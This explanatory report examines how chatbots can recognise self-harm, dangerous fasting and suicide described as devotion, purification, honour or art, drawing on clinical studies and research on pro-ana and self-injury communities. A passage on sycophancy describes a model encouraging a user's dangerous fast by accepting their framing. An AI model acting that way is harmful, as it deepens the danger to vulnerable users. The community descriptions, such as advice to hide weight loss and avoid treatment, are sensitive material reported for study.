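# How conversational AI recognizes self-harm described as devotion, purification, honor or art

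## What it means to give self-harm a higher meaning

Some people who starve, injure or plan to kill themselves describe the act as something valuable, such as an offering, a cleansing, a sacrifice or a work of art. People have long said such things to clergy, friends and doctors, and now they also say them to chatbots. A chatbot has to determine, usually from text alone, whether the person is in danger and how to answer.

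The term "self-destructive act" covers suicide, self-injury and dangerous food restriction. The definition depends on what the person does, whatever they call it, because their name for the act is in dispute.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes suicidal thinking as a range from passive ideation (wishing to be dead without intending to act) through active ideation, planning and intent to preparation and an attempt. People move both ways along this range, sometimes within a single conversation, so a chatbot that judged someone safe at the tenth message may be wrong by the thirtieth.

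Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate damage to one's own body without intent to die. Many people do it to relieve emotional pain. It differs from a suicide attempt, but the two often occur in the same person over time, and past self-injury is among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk. (Saltz and Leibowicz place it at the low end of the same risk scale as suicidal thinking, which sits a little awkwardly with their view that the two are distinct. The field still debates how far they overlap.)

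Disordered eating includes restriction, bingeing and purging, whether or not the person meets the criteria for a diagnosis such as anorexia nervosa. Only food restriction severe enough to endanger health counts as a self-destructive act. The vocabulary of suicide prevention fits it badly, since the person may not want to die or feel that they are injuring anything. Anorexia can be fatal, but it is often egosyntonic, meaning that the person feels it as part of who they are and want to be, not as an illness. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats disordered eating and self-harm as separate categories in its products. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the company says it will notify parents with linked accounts about conversations involving disordered eating, in addition to its existing alerts about self-harm. A severe fast that someone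 describes in religious terms could fall into either category or neither.

### Hiding an act and praising it

Euphemism hides what the act is, while valorizing language presents a self-destructive act as good, holy, noble or beautiful. Tests of AI models often mix the two because both differ from a plain statement that a person wants to hurt themselves.

A person can hide an act of self-harm without giving it a higher meaning, for example by telling a friend that they won't be around much longer. Someone who announces that they are starving themselves for God gives the act a higher meaning but states it openly. A person can also do both, by speaking of a purification and never mentioning food.

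A model that misses a euphemism has not recognized that the user is describing self-harm, and one plain question to the user might have made this clear. When a model goes along with valorizing language, it has usually recognized the act, but its response accepts the user's view that the act is worthy. Engineers can fix some missed euphemisms with a longer list of coded terms, but the list doesn't help when a message already names the act in ordinary words.

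Either sort of wording can leave the risk implicit, meaning the listener must infer it. Clinicians have markers for implicit risk, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite two from the interpersonal theory of suicide: perceived burdensomeness, the belief that one is a burden on others, and thwarted belongingness, the feeling of being cut off from them. Both are signs of pain, but someone who valorizes self-harm may express no pain and can sound calm, proud or grateful.

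Protective factors are circumstances that make a suicide attempt less likely. The list that Saltz and Leibowicz take from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention includes a sense of purpose, religious belief and ties to a faith community or identity group. Someone who describes a self-destructive act as a calling will seem to have several of these, so a system that looks mainly for despair could treat the message as reassuring. This is an inference from the list, not an experimental finding.

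Four framings account for most of the valorizing language at issue:

- Devotion presents the act as an offering to God, to a loved person or to a cause. The suffering counts as proof of love or faith.
- Purification presents the body or the self as dirty, guilty or corrupt, and the act as the way to remove the stain.
- Honor presents the act as a duty, a test of courage or a way to lift shame from oneself or one's family.
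- Art presents the body as material and the injury, the thinness or the death as something to compose and to look at.

One person may use several of them, for different reasons at different times. A fast can be an offering and a cleansing at once.

### One fast, three descriptions

Suppose an adult has eaten nothing for longer than is safe, feels faint, and opens a chatbot. A long fast can upset the balance of salts in the blood, which the heart needs to beat normally. Eating again without medical care can cause refeeding syndrome, a dangerous and sudden shift in those salts. The physical facts are the same in all three versions that follow.

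In the first version, the person describes the fast as a worry. They have stopped eating, feel faint and frightened, and do not know how to start eating again. In the second, they say vaguely that they have been keeping things simple lately and would like to feel less tired. In the third, they call the fast a cleansing, take the faintness as a sign of progress, and want support to continue.

| Wording | What a reader can tell about the act | About the danger | About the wish for help |
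|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | The person states it | The person states it, with a symptom and with fear | The person asks for help to stop |
| Vague | Almost nothing; the words fit many ordinary lives | Only tiredness, which has countless causes | The person wants to feel better, and may or may not want to discuss food |
| Cleansing | The person states it | The symptom is there, but the person counts it as success | The person asks for help to go on |

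The third message contains far more information than the second, because it mentions both the fast and the faintness. But it lacks the person's own judgment that something is wrong, which in the first message left the model little to work out for itself. The person may still want help, since someone may write to a chatbot about a fast partly in the hope that it will object. The wording gives no firm evidence either way.

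Religious vocabulary also does not show that a fast is dangerous. Many people fast as a sanctioned practice, meaning a painful or risky act that a religion, culture or art form accepts. In this example the warning signs are the length of the fast and the faintness, which would be just as serious if the person had never mentioned becoming clean.

If the person had mentioned past treatment for an eating disorder in an earlier message, the vague version would change most, because a question about tiredness would become a reason to ask about food. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something quite different alongside earlier signs of distress. The company trained ChatGPT to use such context and added short, temporary notes that carry it from one conversation to the next.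 It focused this work on acute situations, including suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and did not name disordered eating among them.

### What the model has to do

The central part of a chatbot is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further to answer people in particular ways. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, the company rewards its Claude models for appropriate answers during this training, and it defines "appropriate" from human feedback and its own view of how Claude should behave.

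Before the user writes anything, the product gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that may include guidance on sensitive conversations. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that scans the conversation for signs of risk. When the classifier flags a conversation on Claude.ai, a banner appears that points the user to helplines and other human support.

These parts can fail separately, which makes test results harder to interpret. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. The scores describe the model without that prompt, and the finished product may perform better or worse.

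A good answer to the fasting messages takes four steps: identify the act, judge the danger, infer what the person wants, and choose a reply. A model need not carry these out as separate computations, but separating them helps show where a response went wrong. A model that answers the vague message with tips for beating tiredness failed to identify the act. One that mentions the fast and the faintness but then admires the person's discipline may have identified the act correctly and failed at a later step.

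The act is hardest to identify from the vague wording. The cleansing wording makes it easier, but a model may still classify the fast as a wellness habit or a religious custom without checking for self-harm.

Judging the danger is hard even for clinicians, who combine what a person says with their circumstances and past behavior. Past behavior is the strongest predictor, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to it. Even that history doesn't allow a forecast for any one person. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. It is unreasonable to expect a chatbot to foresee who will act, but more reasonable to expect it to recognize a present danger. This is comparatively easy in the fasting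 example, because faintness during a long fast is a medical warning whatever the person intends.

A user's purpose is often unclear from the text. A novelist writing about a saint's fast, someone alarmed by a sibling's fast, and the person who is fasting may type very similar sentences. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk covers people in distress, people trying to help someone else, and people working on fiction with these themes. The company's classifier looks for all three, since showing a novelist a helpline number does little harm, but the written reply has to suit the particular user. When self-harm is described as purification, there is still a problem even if the request is understood correctly, because doing what the person asks would increase the danger.

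Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or accept the user's description of things, can shape its reply. A sycophantic reply to the cleansing message would be encouragement. Anthropic's analysis of real conversations found that Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counseling chats, typically for safety reasons such as refusing dangerous weight-loss advice. Most people who want coaching want something harmless, so the low rate is not alarming in itself. But it does mean that Claude usually goes along with requests, and that resisting a harmful one depends on recognizing the danger first.

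Recognizing self-harm does not ensure a good reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. When clinicians graded model responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The standard for scoring a model's replies is therefore less settled than the standard for scoring whether it notices that somebody has stopped eating.

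### How many people raise suicide with chatbots

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Some of them may confide only in the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman whose conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her mother learned of them only months after the woman died.

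The best-known figures on suicide come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

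The user base has grown by half since then. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese brief citing Bloomberg, put it at more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. At the same 0.15% rate, that would be about 1.8 million people a week. The rate may have changed, however. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, though NPR was still citing the 0.15% figure in August 2026.

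These numbers are a poor guide to valorizing language. The 0.15% figure counts only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out a person who speaks of cleansing but mentions no plan to die. The figure for messages also includes implicit signs, but only signs of suicide that OpenAI's system detected. Neither figure is meant to count a dangerous fast without suicidal intent.

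The rarity of these messages also limits what a classifier can do. OpenAI describes a trade-off between recall, the share of concerning conversations that a system catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. At the company's rate of 0.05%, 50 of every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 45 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so roughly 4% of its flags would be right. If engineers loosen it until it also catches people who describe a dangerous fast as a cleansing, it will flag many more people who are keeping an ordinary religious fast, asking about a diet or writing a story.

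## Why people describe self-harm as devotion, purification, honor or art

Clinicians mostly learn what self-harm means to someone by asking them. *Non-suicidal reasons for self-harm* (Edmondson, Brennan and House, 2016) reviewed the reasons reported in 152 earlier studies of 29,350 people who had harmed themselves. Questionnaires were used in 113 of the studies and interviews in 39. The review left out studies in which people gave a wish to die as their only reason.

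The reviewers began with eight kinds of reason from two well-known earlier reviews, such as managing distress, punishing oneself and influencing other people. They added a new category when an answer fitted none of the eight, which happened for 27 of the interview studies (69%) and 60 of the questionnaire studies (53%). The new reasons fell into two groups. In one, people described self-harm as a positive experience, for instance a comforting one. In the other, they used it to define who they were, for instance by proving their strength.

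These percentages are shares of studies, and a study counts whether one participant or hundreds gave such a reason. They therefore don't show that more than half of people who self-harm see something good in it. Managing distress came up in over 90% of both kinds of study, and most studies found that individuals had several reasons at once. Someone who takes pride in self-harm may also be using it to manage distress.

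The true share could also be higher than the studies suggest, because few questionnaires ask about positive reasons and one earlier research team discarded answers that did not fit its categories. Researchers also disagree about what an answer means. Edmondson and colleagues found the same quotation interpreted in one paper as an attempt to mark the boundary between self and others, and in another as a way to stop emotional pain. In the few studies that offered "don't know" or "can't remember" as an answer, 15% to 20% of respondents typically chose it. A stated reason is therefore good evidence of how a person understands the act, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

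In *How Do the Psychological Functions of Eating Disorder Behaviours Compare with Self-Harm?*, Ambler, Hill and colleagues (2025) applied the resulting list of reasons to 144 studies of people who restrict food, binge, purge or exercise to excess.

| Reason | Share of self-harm studies | Share of eating-disorder studies |
|---|---|---|
| Managing distress | 93% | 57% |
| Punishment | 61% | 15% |
| Mastery, or a sense of control | 27% | 53% |
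| Validation, such as proving one's strength | 21% | 39% |
| Belonging | 13% | 24% |
| A private language | 13% | None |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the eating-disorder review used no fixed-choice questionnaires, and people may tick "punishment" on a list more readily than they bring it up themselves. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it, because the figure for punishment is still 51% in the self-harm interviews alone. People with eating disorders talk more about control and achievement than people who injure themselves do, and less about what they deserve.

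### Purification and devotion

Someone who feels guilty may believe that they ought to suffer and that suffering will make up for what they did. *Exploring the life stories of young adult men in prison* describes Brendon, who harmed himself as a teenager after his debts had brought trouble to his mother. He told the interviewer that he had realized everything he had done and deserved it. The researchers suggest that he may have been trying to atone, though "atone" is their word. Some of the young women in *A Qualitative Analysis of Perspectives on Self-directed Violence* also believed that they deserved pain. All but three of the participants in that study gave more than one reason, so punishment was seldom the whole explanation.

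People who describe self-harm as cleansing feel that something bad is inside them and that the act lets it out. Edmondson and colleagues found this idea in accounts of self-injury, and Ambler and colleagues found it in accounts of purging and anorexia. This belief gives a person who always feels vaguely bad something definite to do about the feeling, and a reason to do it again if the feeling returns.

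The two reviews are the largest collections of first-hand accounts, but neither shows how many people think of self-harm as purification. Both counted cleansing as a way of managing distress and gave it no separate figure. That choice is defensible, since the person does feel relief.

The Eating Disorder Inventory, a questionnaire widely used by clinicians, has included an asceticism scale since its second edition in 1991. Asceticism here means looking for virtue in self-denial, self-discipline and control over bodily urges. The scale combines responses to statements about spiritual strength and about shame over the body into a single score, so a high score could come from someone who admires self-denial, is disgusted by their own appetite, or both. The scale also does not measure whether the person is fasting dangerously.

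People who describe self-harm as devotion offer their suffering to someone, such as God or a loved one, but there is little clinical evidence about this motive. Some questionnaires in the self-harm review let people say that they wanted to show how much they loved someone, which the reviewers classified as influencing other people. One respondent linked self-injury to the rituals of a religious group, and the reviewers classified that account as belonging. Neither review has a category for religious offering. The motive may be rare, but both reviews covered only studies in English, and the eating disorder studies came mostly from Western countries. Psychologists who ask about mood and relationships may also not hear about religious motives.

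### Why anorexia is rarely a complaint

Serpell and colleagues, in *Anorexia nervosa* (1999), asked patients to write two letters to their illness, one addressing it as a friend and the other as an enemy. The 18 patients all attended an eating disorders unit, according to a summary in *Eating Disorders Review* (1999). Nearly all described anorexia as a kind of guardian, and about half of their positive statements were about feeling safe and protected. They also valued a sense of control and of being special.

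The illness is egosyntonic for people who feel this way, meaning that it fits what they want, so they are unlikely to report it as a problem. People usually go to a doctor because something unwanted is happening to them, but a person who sets out to eat less and succeeds has no such complaint. If they also believe that the illness protects them, an offer of treatment sounds like a threat. Some may refuse treatment because recovery would mean giving up part of who they are. Ambler and colleagues found many studies in which people described the eating disorder as an identity, and one participant explained that she had never had much sense of self without it.

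Even among patients who reach a clinic, many are undecided about change. *Working with adults with anorexia nervosa in an outpatient setting* cites 1997 research in which only about half of patients with anorexia were ready to act on change when they first came. The figure is old and excludes people who didn't come to a clinic, who were probably even less ready.

But in the second letter, the same patients complained of constant thoughts about food, damage to their relationships and feeling that the illness had taken them over. They held both views at once and expressed whichever one the researchers asked for. Someone who tells a chatbot that their fast is a cleansing may also have complaints they haven't mentioned. The study had only 18 patients and its researchers called it exploratory, so nobody can say how often this is the case.

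### Honor, duty and the belief that one is a burden

The sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the classic account of suicide as duty in *Suicide* (1897). He thought the strength of a person's ties to a group affected their risk. *The Social Roots of Suicide* explains the protective side of his theory, in which people with dense ties to family, faith or community find more purpose in life and feel their personal troubles less. Durkheim called suicide that results from too few ties "egoistic". He also thought ties could be too strong. In what he called altruistic suicide, people belong to the group so completely that they place little value on their own lives. He included deaths that custom demands, deaths that it honors but does not demand, and deaths in which a believer hopes to unite with God. His category therefore covers the honor framing and part of the devotion framing.

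The psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide starts from how people see themselves. The idea most relevant here is perceived burdensomeness, which in its strongest form is the belief that one's death would benefit others. *Psychological Risk Factors in the Transition from Suicidal Ideation to Suicidal Behavior* divides it into self-hatred, which includes shame and self-blame, and the belief that one is a liability to the people one is close to. That belief sometimes rests on a misreading of what other people feel.

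Durkheim and Joiner can explain the same statement in opposite ways. If a man says his family would do better without him, Durkheim would say he values the family too much to weigh his own life against it, while Joiner would say he has decided that he is worth nothing to them.

A case in *From Querulous to Suicidal* shows how hard it is to separate the two. A man whom the researchers call M. Maubert had lost more than 30,000 euros to a swindler and failed to get redress in court. His children had requested a hearing that would place him under guardianship. He felt he was a burden and said his death would benefit his children. The researchers classify this as altruistic suicidal thinking in Durkheim's sense because he spoke from guilt and duty. But they also describe him as utterly lonely, whereas Durkheim attributed altruistic suicide to having too many social ties. Joiner's theory fits him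 better because it combines feeling like a burden with feeling that one doesn't belong.

*Understanding Risk Factors for Suicide Among Older People in Rural China* raises a similar difficulty. Six studies in this review describe older people who ended their lives to spare their children expense, in some cases after an illness with high medical bills, although their children were supportive and willing to pay. The review's conclusion that these deaths came from selflessness and not despair seems too quick. The bills were real, but that doesn't mean the children would have been better off without their parent. A parent who believes they would be, despite their willingness to help, holds a belief that Joiner's theory treats as a warning sign.

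People can also be ready to sacrifice themselves without any wish to die. Bélanger (2013), in *The Psychology of Martyrdom*, developed a questionnaire that measures how ready someone is to give up their life and well-being for a cause. A parent or a rescue worker might score high on it and be in no danger of harming themselves. Someone willing to die to save others would gladly accept a way to save them and survive, but that would not satisfy someone who wants to die. When a man says his death would free his family from debt, it matters whether he would be relieved if somebody paid the debt off.

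In practice the two wishes overlap. Three of Bélanger's twelve studies, on what motivates self-sacrifice, indicated that people become more willing to sacrifice themselves when their sense of personal worth is lowered. This fits a theory that people want to matter, and that a cause is one way to feel significant again after a humiliation or a failure. If the theory is right, someone who talks of restoring honor may be sincere about the cause and also in a good deal of pain.

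Leenaars, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Martyrs' Last Letters*, looked for that pain by comparing the letters of 33 Korean people who had killed themselves for a cause with 33 suicide notes by otherwise similar people. The same psychological characteristics could account for both sets of deaths, and the pain in the martyrs' letters was even more unbearable. The clearest difference was that the martyrs expressed no ambivalence. Suicide prevention depends heavily on ambivalence, since a person who is unsure about dying still has some reason to accept help. A calm and settled message about sacrifice is therefore not evidence that the person is safe.

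Everyone who wrote the 66 documents died, so the study cannot show how many people write this way and live. Some of the martyrs may also have had doubts that they left out because their letters were meant to further a cause.

*The Martyrdom Effect in Judgment* (2026) found in six experiments with 4,861 participants that people in the United States thought better of someone who died for a cause, even when that person had done harm. A friend who hears a suicide plan described as a sacrifice may feel some of the same admiration when the speaker needs them to object.

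### Self-injury as expression

Studies of individuals contain little about people who regard an injury as art, but more about people who use it to express something. *A Necessary Pain* (2024), a review of young people's experiences, found that some used wounds and scars instead of words as a cry for help. They saw the pain as necessary and rarely got the help they needed.

In 20 of the studies that Edmondson and colleagues reviewed (13%), participants described wanting to see their feelings in a visible form. It was not always clear that they meant anyone else to look, so this was closer to a private language than to communication with other people. In four studies, the marks served as reminders of particular events. To someone who cannot put a feeling into words, a visible mark can seem to confirm that the feeling is real.

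Ambler and colleagues found no accounts in the eating-disorder literature of people using starvation as a private record of their feelings. They did find people who used their thinness to tell others how much they were hurting, which they classified as influencing other people. From what people have told researchers so far, keeping a private record seems more typical of self-injury than of starvation.

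A person who calls their injury a composition is claiming that it has value for a viewer. The studies do not separate that claim from the need to express a feeling, so they are not evidence about art in the ordinary sense. But they do give a listener some reason to wonder what the feeling is.

### Whether the meaning predicts the danger

The evidence does not show that people who see self-harm as holy or noble are in greater danger than people who are ashamed of it. After reviewing 152 studies, Edmondson and colleagues wrote that the role of stated reasons as risk factors for further self-harm or suicide "remains unclear".

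The best evidence concerns perceived burdensomeness, because researchers have measured it and then followed people over time. For *Interpersonal theory of suicide* (2020), Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues recruited 308 adults who had been admitted to 13 German hospitals after a suicide attempt or with severe suicidal thoughts. They obtained full information over the next 12 months on 175 of them, 43 of whom attempted suicide during that time.

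Patients who had felt more of a burden at the start were more likely to be among the 43. Each increase of one standard deviation on the burdensomeness scale (roughly the distance from an average patient to one in the top sixth) multiplied the odds of an attempt by 2.34. For a patient with a 25% risk, that increase would raise the risk to about 44%. The scale was only moderately good as a screening test. A randomly chosen patient who made an attempt would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

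The rest of Joiner's theory did worse. It predicts that people attempt suicide when they feel like a burden, feel that they do not belong, and also have the capability to act, meaning a high tolerance for pain and little fear of death. The combination did not predict attempts in this study. Nor did the patients who made an attempt score higher than the others on pain tolerance or fearlessness. This matters for valorizing language, in which people often present endurance and fearlessness as virtues. A listener who knew the theory might take such boasts as a sign that the person is able to act, and the German data give little support for reading them that way. (More than 40% of the original patients dropped out of the analysis, so the negative results are not the last word either.)

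Research on younger people gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a systematic review, found mixed support for the theory, but several studies linked suicidal thoughts to feeling like a burden and not to a lack of belonging. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* likewise found that only burdensomeness was independently linked to the risk of suicidal behavior. That study measured everything at one time, so it could not show whether the feeling or the risk came first.

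Someone who listens only for talk of being a burden would miss many people at risk. In *The hidden risk factors behind of suicidal behavior in medical students*, 185 Mexican students with suicidal behavior gave their reasons. Of these, 42 (22.7%) said they felt like a burden, 51 named self-hatred, and 54 said they wanted to die.

The questionnaire that Forkmann and colleagues used includes blunt statements of the belief, such as that the people in one's life would be happier without one. Someone who speaks of lifting shame from the family may believe the same thing, so it is reasonable to ask that person directly about suicide. But the researchers did not test whether people who describe the belief as a duty run the same risk as people who state it plainly.

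There is no comparable follow-up evidence for purification, devotion or art, but a few findings suggest how the meaning could make things worse. According to Eating Disorders Review, some patients were ambivalent about treatment because they valued their beliefs. Ambler and colleagues report that people in several studies thought they were not yet ill enough to deserve help, and one participant concluded that she had to become more ill first. If this is common, pride in the illness could both delay care and make the illness more severe. But these accounts come from people researchers had already found, and neither review compares them with people who saw nothing good in what they were doing. Neither reports whether people who give the act a higher meaning hide it more. They might conceal it from outsiders because it is sacred to them, or be proud enough to show it.

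To settle the matter, a study would have to record how people describe their self-harm in their own words when they first ask for help, then follow them for some years. It would also have to account for past self-harm and record people's descriptions more than once, because their reasons change between episodes.

People who don't want to die may still be in danger. Only five of the 144 eating-disorder studies included anyone who aimed to die, yet Ambler and colleagues say eating disorders have the highest mortality of all mental disorders.

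### When people mean what they say

Edmondson and colleagues disagree with clinicians who would treat all of these meanings as symptoms to get past, because many of the goals people describe, such as strength, belonging or a sense of who one is, are goals that anybody might have. In their view, the problem is how the person pursues them. They observe that current treatment tends to address self-harm as a symptom of an underlying problem, such as poor control of emotions. To complement this, they suggest that therapists accept that the act may do something good for the person and help them reach the same goal by less harmful means, though they concede that hardly anyone has tested this approach.

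*Valued attributes of professional support for people who repeatedly self-harm* (Sass, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed what these people find useful in professional help. They valued a good working relationship with the professional, whatever the type of therapy, and wanted help that centered on their own needs and experience of self-harm. A person who explains that a fast is an offering and gets back a standard paragraph about illness has reason to think that their explanation was ignored.

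A person can be sincere about why they are doing something and still be mistaken about themselves or other people, as the older parents in rural China may have been about their children. Such beliefs can also change. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* describes a treatment for hospitalized young people that targeted their belief that they were a burden. Afterward, they felt less of a burden and less cut off from others, and their suicidal thoughts had eased.

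## How online communities teach and enforce these meanings

Sternudd (2023), in *Walking Wounded*, reports from earlier research that people can find their self-injury hard to make sense of at first. It can become more meaningful once they put it into texts and images, especially when they share these online. Someone who joins a community also finds that its members already have words for what they do.

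The best-known examples are pro-ana communities, online groups that treat anorexia as an identity or an achievement. The label is imprecise because many pro-ana sites also encourage recovery (Osler and Krueger, 2021, *ProAna Worlds*). Self-injury communities are also mixed. Gradin Franzén and Gottzén (2011), in *The beauty of blood?*, cite research that found that some groups opposed self-injury, some favored it, and some had members who held each view.

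### Learning the words

Newcomers to online groups quickly pick up the local way of writing. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) cites several studies in which newcomers' language grew closer to the group's over their first few comments. None of the studies it names is about self-harm, but self-harm groups probably follow the same pattern. *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm and suicidal behaviour* describes a self-harm forum, set up for research, whose young members had expectations about how self-harm should be discussed and asked moderators to step in.

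*Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (Sukhija, Mancinelli and colleagues, 2025) studied the slang of two large Reddit communities. The researchers couldn't work out some of the words until they found a post that defined the most popular ones. They took 16 words from it, identified the five most common, and collected 410 posts that contained at least one of the five, along with the replies. Three coders then gave each post a single main theme.

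The most common themes were belonging (103 posts) and medical care (102), followed by sarcasm and self-deprecation (67) and curiosity about self-harm (54). People asked what the words meant in four posts and said they disliked the words in two. One of the people who disliked them objected that members were giving cute nicknames to something serious.

Most of this slang is euphemism, which keeps outsiders from understanding and gives members the pleasure of sharing a private language. But some of the words also rank injuries by severity, which gives people something to be proud of. Sukhija and colleagues classed 25 posts under self-worth and validation, including nine that treated self-injury as an achievement and seven about how severe or frequent it was. Both communities had rules against glorifying self-harm. One also forbade members to claim that worse injuries made them more "valid",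 presumably because some had been doing so.

The sample included only posts with slang, so the counts don't show how common any of these attitudes is among members. Insider vocabulary is weak evidence of pride, because even in these posts, companionship and wound care each came up about four times as often as self-worth.

Tone was also a poor guide. The community with looser rules had 59 sarcastic posts, compared with 8 in the stricter one, and software that scores emotional wording rated the looser community's posts as less negative. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that the jokes hid distress. The software also relied on a dictionary that probably lacks the slang, and it could not read text in images, which only the looser community had.

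### Earning a place

For *'I Love You to the Bones'* (2007), Ward spent seven months in 2003 observing a pro-ana forum and interviewed 20 people there. Members spoke of anorexia as a woman they loved, obeyed and feared. They signed each message with their measurements and goals in a standard format, which showed newcomers what the group valued.

Pro-ana sites also carried letters to and from "Ana," anorexia imagined as a woman. Her letters promised beauty and control, and people wrote back confessing that they had failed her. Researchers had asked clinic patients to write to anorexia as a friend and as an enemy, but people on these sites wrote without being asked, for readers who were familiar with such letters.

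People who take part quickly receive approval. *Problematic internet use and its relationship with eating disorders* describes groups in which people post diaries of their weight loss and others praise their thinness and urge them to stay strong. Many of these users say that nobody in their offline lives understands them, so the praise matters more to them.

Members also have to show that they belong, but in a text forum nobody can see anyone else's body. In *Pro-Anorexia Communities and Online Interaction*, Boero and Pascoe (2012) found that pro-ana groups worried constantly about impostors. Members used group rituals and methods of their own to make their bodies evident online. According to Osler and Krueger, members may insult or expel people they suspect of merely wanting to diet. Newcomers therefore have a reason to sound more committed than they feel, and a declaration of devotion may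 be partly a bid for acceptance.

In the Swedish self-injury community that Gradin Franzén and Gottzén observed for two months in 2007, members called their scars both beautiful and repulsive. They defended self-injury as a legitimate way to cope but also described it as sick. The researchers argue that members needed to talk in both ways to seem authentic, since someone who only admired the injuries would not seem to have suffered. Ward found something similar in talk about anorexia. One member said that anyone who arrived asking for diet tips would hear that anorexia was a disease. Another told Ward that she had always been miserable, and shortly afterward said that she sometimes felt proud of her willpower.

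### How recovery comes to look like disloyalty

*'You Are Not Alone, We've Got You'* (Tragantzopoulou, Fixsen and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of 24 websites that promote eating disorders with that of 43 healthy-eating sites. On the sites promoting eating disorders, users wrote of "we" and warned one another about outsiders. They advised each other to hide their weight loss and avoid treatment. Some posted psalms to anorexia as a goddess who protects, guides and punishes. Self-appointed coaches advertised how harsh they were, and some users said they would accept punishment.

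In this vocabulary, eating a meal breaks a promise and a therapist is an outsider who wants it broken, so recovery means betraying the goddess and the friends who worship her.

Vows alone are a poor sign of danger, however. The healthy-eating sites also asked readers to be faithful to their diets, and some described processed food as a demon to fight. The difference lay in what followed a lapse. Healthy-eating sites promised a happier and stronger self to those who kept going, while the other sites told people who ate to hate and punish themselves. (Tragantzopoulou and colleagues used only sites that anyone could open, so closed groups may be milder or worse.)

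Osler and Krueger explain why arguing with members can fail, using a distinction from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. People in an "epistemic bubble" haven't heard other views, so new information can burst the bubble, while people in an "echo chamber" have learned in advance to distrust anyone who disagrees. When a parent begs a member of a pro-ana group to eat, the member already believes that outsiders don't understand and that refusing them takes strength, so the plea becomes another chance to prove commitment. Osler and Krueger base this philosophical argument on other researchers' observations and did not measure how often criticism has this effect.

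There is some evidence that pro-anorexia users pay attention mainly to one another. For *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), Lerman, Chu and colleagues collected 2.6 million posts about dieting, body image and eating disorders from 557,000 Twitter users and mapped who reposted whom. Users in the pro-anorexia clusters mostly reposted one another and had few links to the rest of the network. On Reddit, which had banned pro-anorexia forums, discussion of eating disorders was more closely connected to other topics.

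The researchers compare the process to radicalization, as *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023) did earlier. In the theory they use, a person who feels insignificant finds a story that justifies extreme behavior and a network that confirms the story. The theory starts from the same wish to matter that Bélanger's work on self-sacrifice suggested. The comparison is plausible, but a map of reposts doesn't show what people believe. Lerman and colleagues also could not tell people with eating disorders from people who were only discussing them.

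Community members come across as less militant in interviews. Most of Ward's participants were torn about recovery, and some thought they might be ready for it one day. For *Alarming Engagements?*, Lavis (2014) interviewed users of pro-ana sites and observed an inpatient clinic. Many of the users in their thirties visited the sites every day, sometimes for hours, but tended never to post. Lavis describes them as being in stasis or even trapped. People like these may find recovery frightening or out of reach without seeing it as a betrayal of anyone. None of these studies followed a newcomer from a first post to a refusal of treatment, so the path from learning the words to rejecting recovery is pieced together from different people at different stages.

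### How much of the language is religious

In *Religious and Spiritual Dimensions of Pro-Ana Discourse on X*, Elrod and Trifonopoulos (2025) tried to measure the religious part of this discourse. They collected 2,396 English-language posts that US accounts published on X, formerly Twitter, between January 2020 and January 2025. Each post included a hashtag from a pro-ana list and a keyword related to eating disorders, and presented pro-ana practices as valuable. They excluded reposts, advertisements, verified accounts, and posts about advocacy or recovery.

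The researchers separated the hashtags from the rest of each post and ran both through LIWC-22, a program that calculates what share of the words in a text belongs to categories such as religion or food. They compared the results with the program's norms for Twitter.

| Category of words | Hashtags | Post text | Twitter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 5.93% | 0.93% | 0.54% |
| Body | 14.70% | 6.86% | 2.17% |
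| Food | 4.74% | 3.71% | 0.61% |
| Social ties | 1.22% | 1.73% | 4.29% |
| Anxiety | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| Death | 0.46% | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Religious words were 11 times as common in the hashtags as in ordinary tweets, but only 1.7 times as common in the post text. The post text also scored much higher on a measure of personal, self-disclosing language. Elrod and Trifonopoulos conclude that the hashtags serve as group slogans that make starvation sacred, while people describe their own experience in the text. Words for anxiety and death were slightly rarer in the post text than in ordinary tweets, so a filter searching for them would have found little.

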